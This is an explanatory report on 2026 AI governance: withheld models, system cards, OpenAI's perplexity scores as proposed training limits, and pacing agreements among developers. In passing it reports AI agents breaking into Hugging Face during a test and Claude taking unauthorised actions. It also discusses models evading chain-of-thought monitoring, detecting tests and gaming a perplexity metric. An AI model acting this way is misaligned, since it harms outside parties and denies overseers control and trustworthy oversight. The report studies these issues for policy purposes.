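Publishing the proofs but not the model works well for mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. Outsiders learn much less about the model. They can see that it is very capable, which may encourage rivals to build one like it, but they cannot test whether it is dangerous. Publishing the proofs is also good advertising, so outsiders can infer little from it about whether OpenAI withheld the model for safety or for profit.

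### Managed access in biology

Some developers of biological AI release their models but leave certain data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with data on viruses that infect humans. A user undid the exclusion within a month, so leaving data out can stop casual misuse of an open-weight model, but not misuse by someone who has the data and the means to train the model further.

Biologists have had more success restricting access to particular results. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins enough for them to evade some of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers to improve it, but the updated programs still missed some designs.

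The paper describes the problem openly, but the sensitive data and code are available only in tiers. A separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews who is asking and why, and requires a stronger case for more sensitive material.

In 2012 the US biosecurity board could not find an agency willing to do this for the bird flu papers. The 2025 team had arranged for one before publishing its study. The team could also notify the small number of developers able to improve the screening software. The arrangement depends on DNA companies using the improved software, and a customer can still look for one that doesn't.

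### How long does withholding last?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the most capable models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Copying GPT-2 took a similar time, though today's models are far more capable.

| What the developer withheld | How long until others had it | How they got it |
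|---|---|---|
| Full-size GPT-2 | About six months | Students rebuilt it |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | 12 days | A leak |
| Virus data left out of Evo 2 | Under a month | A user trained the model further |
| Abilities of leading closed models | About four months on average | Open-weight developers caught up |
| Abilities on cyber tasks | Four to seven months | Open-weight developers caught up |

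The averages may be misleading in either direction. Developers sometimes tune their models to score well on standard tests, so an open-weight model with an equal score may be less useful in practice. But a government or a well-funded criminal group may have a comparable private model before anyone releases one, and someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for a release.

Comparing public release dates also leaves out the months when a company keeps a model to itself. Suppose a developer gives defenders a model four months before releasing it publicly, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the public release. The defenders then have eight months with the model before the open-weight one appears. If the open-weight developers were working independently and would have finished on the same date anyway, those eight months came only from the first developer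 being ahead. If they learned by studying the public version, delaying its release also slowed them down.

### What defenders can do with four months

Four months is enough to fix an ordinary software flaw. In 2021, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported to them. Adding the 30 days allowed for installation brings the total to 82 days.

A model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. A team that receives 300 reports and can check and fix five a week will have dealt with about 85 after four months. Defenders therefore need to start with the flaws that are easiest to exploit and the programs that most other software depends on. They can use the same model to draft and test repairs, but somebody still has to check that the repairs do not break anything.

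Organisations without early access mostly have to wait for their suppliers. They can install updates promptly, disconnect systems that don't need to be online and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. These steps will not help much with old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates.

Four months can also be enough to change some social habits. A bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money. DNA companies can update their screening software in that time. But a new vaccine may not be ready, and replacing the world's encryption will take years, so defenders have to begin work on those dangers long before an open-weight model catches up.

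## What do AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities?

When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models in 2026, they announced that the models were dangerously good at hacking but withheld the weights and most details of the training. American physicists in 1940, by contrast, withheld their results on fission and did not tell the public why.

A company that sells access to a model cannot hide the model's abilities for long, because customers will find them. People who repair software or screen DNA orders also need a warning before similar models spread. Warning of a model's dangerous capabilities also serves the company's commercial interest, because it advertises how capable the model is.

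### What a system card contains

Developers make most of these disclosures in a system card, a report on a new model that usually comes out when the model does. In it, the company typically describes the training in general terms, gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and explains what safeguards it has added. The company also states whether the model has reached any of its capability thresholds. Each threshold is the level of ability at which a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would become serious. The company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

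In its June 2026 card for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model might help a capable group a good deal without helping it make a new kind of weapon. But outsiders can't repeat the tests on a version without safeguards, so they have to trust Anthropic's judgment about whether the model crossed the threshold.

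Even a detailed card may not show whether a model is dangerous. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

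In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose those tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

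The companies have usually published something, but not always on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any results from its safety tests. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company clearly breached the White House text, which set no deadline for a report and left room to argue about which releases were "significant". But as Transformer points out, for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested Gemini for dangerous abilities at all.

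Voluntary reporting also puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. A developer that tests thoroughly may have to announce an alarming result that a less thorough one would have missed. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He also wanted them to disclose a dangerous ability soon after noticing it, which may be months before release.

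### What the law now requires

Some of these promises have since become law. Laws in California and New York cover companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law also places lighter duties on smaller companies that train such models. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

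| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Broadly similar | Test models, reduce serious risks and document both for the regulator |
| **Serious incidents** | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay |

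California's SB 53 requires Google to publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, rather than weeks later. But companies still set their own thresholds and may redact trade secrets. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties.

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. California requires a public report when the company makes a model available to others. Before that, a large developer must send state officials a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not see it. The European rules mainly concern models on the market and largely exempt purely internal use. Companies therefore still mostly decide whether to tell the public about a dangerous unreleased model.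 This gap matters because internal use can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### OpenAI publishes its training scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed scores for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, including one it had not released. No law required this. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

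The scores measure how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

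Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. A perfect predictor would average zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, here about 2.15, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers use held-out text, which the model has not seen in training, because otherwise it could do well by memorising.

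The third column of this table converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
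| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| The next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These small differences compound over a long text. A model that scores 0.70 assigns a typical 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model scoring 0.76 does.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after the company moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects something similar in AI research, with a rush of basic advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

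These thresholds are weaker evidence than they look in the table. OpenAI matched abilities to scores after the fact, using a single series of models, and other things also changed between models. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He also does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for it.

### The proposal for common limits

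Pachocki used the figures to argue for two agreements among developers. The first would set shared standards for testing models in the next window and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, in time for their first use. In the second, developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Pachocki tied the limits to monitoring because he expects current monitoring methods to become less effective. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expects the chain of thought to reveal less as models improve, and models to detect tests more often. He gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone that would let companies go past the first limit. They would then agree on the next limit. He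 thinks AI will help with this safety work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining.

In an earlier essay, which OpenAI's forum reproduces as *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader measures were necessary. His November proposal is more specific about what those measures might be, but it is incomplete because he named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Sam Altman endorsed it the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing.

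### Can one score work for every company?

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a file of code, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 800. If the first company's tokeniser (the program that divides the text) splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.80. If the second company's tokeniser splits it into 1,200, its model scores 0.67 and appears to have passed through Pachocki's next window, though it predicts the file no better.

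This problem already exists, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they were not proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment was not hard. They seem to be right about the arithmetic, since the two models in the example get the same score if both companies divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim still objected that rivals should not have to explain why a rule needs changing before it is fair to them.

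The choice of test text is harder to adjust for. OpenAI tested its models on internal code, which rivals don't have, and a model trained on similar code would do better on it. Pachocki listed this weakness but said companies could find ways to compare models once they had committed to transparency. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

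A more serious objection is that the score covers only pretraining. Developers teach a model to reason step by step and to use tools later, during post-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years separate them. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025.

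Pachocki answers that new abilities originate in pretraining and that later stages bring them out. He also wants limits based on "other measurements," which he did not specify. Larsen and colleagues are less confident, and find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

A model can also get a better (lower) perplexity score by being more confident, even if it is right less often. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 gets every question right and scores 0.67. A model that gives the correct answer 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth gets one wrong but scores 0.33. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the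 more accurate one. Pachocki accepts that the score matches no particular task, but he cares about it because a fall in the score tends to bring entirely new abilities.

He also noted that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* quotes his warning that near this floor smaller gains "will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". If the floor were 0.60, for example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence as scores approached the floor.

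### What a limit would do to the score

If perplexity were used to set a limit, rather than only as a measurement, companies would have a reason to want a high score instead of a low one. Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to cheat by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give every Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that but might miss subtler versions. Even an honest company could change its tokeniser or training method in ways that make the score hard to interpret. Somebody would need to inspect the code and data, but Pachocki did not say who.

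A limit on finished models would not stop a company from finding better training methods and saving them for later. The company could then catch up quickly if the agreement ended, and a rival outside the agreement could use the methods at once if someone stole them. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a proposal that also restricted stockpiling unused methods, but they still favour this one because it would give some extra time and developers could tighten the standard later.

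### Does announcing a danger speed up a race?

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. His critics have said less about this drawback than about the metric, but it matters because warnings have sped up dangerous work before. The French fission paper of April 1939 prompted physicists in several countries to alert their governments.

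An announcement can speed up a race even if it contains no method, because it shows rivals that expensive research can succeed, as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built. It may also persuade a government that it must not come second. Rivals who read OpenAI's post learned that its pretraining scores had improved steeply in 2026 after years of little change, that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and that it expects further improvement. A laboratory that had concluded pretraining was nearly exhausted would have good reason to reconsider.

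This may not have made much difference. The leading developers were already racing, and could see from OpenAI's products and its published mathematics that its models had improved. They also cannot place their own models precisely on OpenAI's scale, because the text of the test is private. Keeping the text private limits what rivals learn, but it also makes the scores useless for setting a common limit. If companies adopt a shared test, each will see exactly how far ahead the others are, and a company that is slightly behind may speed up.

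A third party could reduce the problem by running the test confidentially and announcing only whether a model had crossed the limit. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might do this. Rivals would learn little, but the public would have to trust the tester. California already makes a similar trade-off by keeping summaries of internal risk confidential between companies and the state.

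Rivals learned from OpenAI's figures, but the figures also let outsiders check, though imperfectly, the company's claims about its own progress. Mowshowitz took the graph as further evidence that progress is accelerating and called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores. He thought the trend within one company's models mattered most at first, so comparisons between companies could wait. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI admitted that it had held out only a small amount of data.

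The disclosure is less useful to people who have to prepare for particular dangers. A browser maker that learns that a new model can find browser flaws knows what to repair, and a company that screens DNA orders can act on a report about disguised toxins. Neither can do much with a report that an unknown capability may appear at a score of 0.69. A government could use the score to decide when to begin closer testing, provided the company reports it before using the model.

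## Can AI developers agree to slow down together?

In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, and two of those companies paused some of their own training. Each company decided to pause on its own, and no company has signed anything that obliges it to wait for the others. The company heads mostly want pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development.

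### Promises made before 2026

AI researchers made an early promise of this kind in January 2017, at the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. One of their 23 Asilomar AI Principles says teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another calls for strict controls on systems designed to improve themselves. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed. The principles did not set out what cooperation would involve or who would check it, so a company could build models as fast as it liked without clearly breaking them.

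An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers in March 2023 to go six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

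*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to the timing, but companies and governments could have spent six months in 2023 working out how to verify that developers had slowed down, which they still could not do in 2026.

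Anthropic had made a firmer promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued mainly that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. This matches the trust game described earlier, in which holding back makes sense only if the others will probably do the same. But rivals can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite once it becomes hard to keep.

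### From a staff letter to a White House accord

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the whole field. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that Amodei signed too. It also reported the complaint that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, partly agreed and wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

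At least some of the signatories wanted only to limit a future acceleration. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused some training. In August OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Anthropic's pause came after its own models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

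The companies gave something up by pausing, but outsiders had no say in when the pauses began or ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies were still not using the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step straight away, but the other two remained proposals because they depended on other people.

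Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything in that post. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis said that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In July he had proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

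On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee them. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It mainly covers how companies supervise themselves, and a company could follow it in full without delaying the training of any model.

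### The statements of 30 November

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals on 30 November, and Hassabis endorsed a statement by the British prime minister at about the same time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* was the most detailed. It outlined a US federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| | What Anthropic does now | What Amodei asks Congress to require |
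|---|---|---|
| Using a new model in research on its successors | Waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Training | Has delayed pretraining of its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January | A risk assessment before training or internal use; no training past set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |
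| Release | Has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block unsafe models |
| Outside scrutiny | Has begun working with embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access |

Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. The company also says it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including some of the company's most senior capabilities researchers. Anthropic's rivals are not required to take any of these steps.

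The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A two-week wait would slow it only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast and the company waits *w* days before using it, the next model arrives *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days later than it would have, provided the research takes longer than the wait. For a model that makes research one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30. The wait also gives staff time to test a model before it helps to build its successor, and even two weeks could be useful for that.

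The six-week delay is larger but still short compared with what Amodei thinks safety work needs. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. About nine such delays would add up to one year. Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though other news may have moved them.

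In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed two principles. The first was to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise over time. The second was that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. These thresholds might be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They did not set a number for the limit or name anyone to enforce it, and Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

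OpenAI had unilaterally paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and decided to keep publishing its perplexity scores. It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. That uncertainty is a good reason to want a common rule.

Hassabis gave the vaguest of the three statements. He shared online a warning from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human instruction. According to the Chinese news report *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (凤凰网, 2026), Hassabis wrote that human oversight and evolving safety standards were essential and that he looked forward to working with governments. He did not commit Google to a delay. He also handed the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in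 August.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, but their leaders do not meet until that November. He quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

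### Can outsiders check who has slowed down?

A company will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same. Amodei proposes putting evaluators from an outside organisation, such as the non-profit METR, inside each company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He promised evaluators at Anthropic desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

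With that much access, an evaluator could check most of what a pacing agreement would cover. Computer records show when a training run began, how much computing power it used, and whether researchers opened a new model during its 14-day wait. Someone who only tests the model after release can learn almost none of this.

Anthropic has already let METR publish one useful and somewhat alarming finding that bears on pacing. After the company let it review internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

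But Anthropic had invited METR in, and both companies can withdraw the access they have promised, so an evaluator who publishes something damaging may not be invited back. Mowshowitz also wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, a company can meet a general promise of access while withholding the records that would show whether it had slowed down.

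Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR has no such powers, and even they can grow too close to the people they watch. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 but denied that her findings were the reason. ProPublica reported on the recordings in 2014. A law could make AI evaluators more independent by letting a public body choose them, pay them from a common fund and punish a company that shut them out.

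### Why competition law gets in the way

Even if AI developers could check on one another, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law since 1890, bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn most agreements to fix prices or cut output without asking whether they did any good, because customers pay more for less.

A pact to slow down can look much like an agreement to cut output. Suppose four AI companies would each have released three models next year, and they agree to release two each instead. Customers then get eight new models rather than twelve, and no company has to worry that a rival will take its business by releasing more.

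The companies could reply that their pact limits only training, which is not a product they sell. A court might then weigh the agreement's effects but still find it illegal. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for allegedly conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their alleged agreement was said to harm the public, while a pacing agreement is meant to protect it, but both involve rivals agreeing not to outdo one another in research.

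Good motives may not make the agreement legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, holding that if competition is dangerous in some industry, Congress has to make the exception.

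Private plaintiffs can also sue, and if they win they collect three times their losses. *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in September 2026, has already put the issue before a court. Amodei conceded that month that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. When Anthropic called for coordinated pacing earlier, it asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism".

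The government may not give that support. The Business Times reported in September that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate. Those enforcers work for a president who has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, so they have little political reason to make an exception for an agreement to slow down.

Companies still have several legal ways to slow down:

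- Each can slow down alone and say why. Rivals may copy it, as OpenAI copied the promise on evaluators, provided that each decides independently. The more explicitly a company offers to slow down if others do, the more its offer looks like an invitation to collude.
- They can lobby together for a law. Competition law generally does not punish companies for jointly petitioning the government, even when the law they want would reduce competition. If Congress then orders every developer to wait 90 days, they are obeying a statute and don't need a pact.
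- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.
- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It requires an administration that wants the agreement.
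- They can set common safety tests and share reports of incidents. Courts are usually more lenient towards technical standards, as long as companies do not use them to shut out competitors or agree on release dates.

So far the companies have mostly acted alone and asked for laws. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, also called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. These would make a slowdown easier to check but would not themselves slow anyone down. Having the same evaluator work inside several rival companies would add a complication, because the evaluator would have to avoid passing one company's plans to another.

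### Are the incumbents protecting themselves?

Some critics think the leading companies want rules mainly because rules would protect them. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or its largest companies get rules that serve their own interests.

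Even a useful rule can favour large companies, because many costs of complying are fixed. If testing and audits cost a developer $10 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one earning $100 million. The smaller company might give up, leaving the larger one with one less competitor.

The objection is weaker against rules written only for the largest developers. California and New York already apply their strictest requirements only to large companies, and Congress could do the same. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for immunity and a single weak federal standard.

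However, Anthropic's lobbyists reportedly backed a weaker bill than the one Amodei describes. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said the only federal bill they had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Bullock does not believe the company supported this draft by accident. He proposed writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. Amodei has said that advocating for such legislation will be one of his top priorities.

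A related worry is that the companies are forming a cartel. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and if all the leading companies slowed down together, they could spend less and keep their customers. Newcomers trying to catch up would face limits already in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks in its full headline whether the proposal is a safety pause or a "strategic retreat", and argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

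So far, the companies do not look much like a cartel. Anthropic delayed its training and its releases without any assurance that the others would cut back too, which a cartel member would want. A future agreement on when to train or release models would deserve more suspicion, especially if the companies wrote its terms in private and could keep it going after the safety problem had been solved. An end date and a public regulator would reduce the risk of collusion.

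### Rivals who carry on, and people who want a ban

Google's recent progress shows how little one company can slow the field by holding back. In an interview with the Financial Times published on 30 November, Kavukcuoglu credited Google DeepMind's faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors, though he said human oversight remained essential. The company had released four new Gemini models in recent months, including one in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. If customers can switch to Gemini, a delay at Anthropic makes Anthropic's own models safer but gives society little extra time.

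Amodei thinks one company's good practices spread to others, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise on evaluators suggests that one company can influence another. But letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of training, and no other company has publicly matched Anthropic's delay.

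The usual argument against a slowdown that covers only American companies is that Chinese developers could catch up. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down. Amodei thinks the United States can make up for this by restricting China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres, and by protecting model weights from theft. The National reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on chip controls. The argument is also weaker if American models help Chinese developers advance, because slower progress at the frontier would then slow both countries.

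Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators cannot approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to predict reliably what a model might do. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei wants government tests to stop dangerous models, but Britain's AI Security Institute has just described the science behind those tests as limited.

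The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Every American developer would have to obey it, so it would not depend on trust between companies and would avoid the antitrust problem. Officials would still need to decide when a model had come too close to the forbidden level, the same measurement problem as with Amodei's thresholds. The law also would not bind developers in China.

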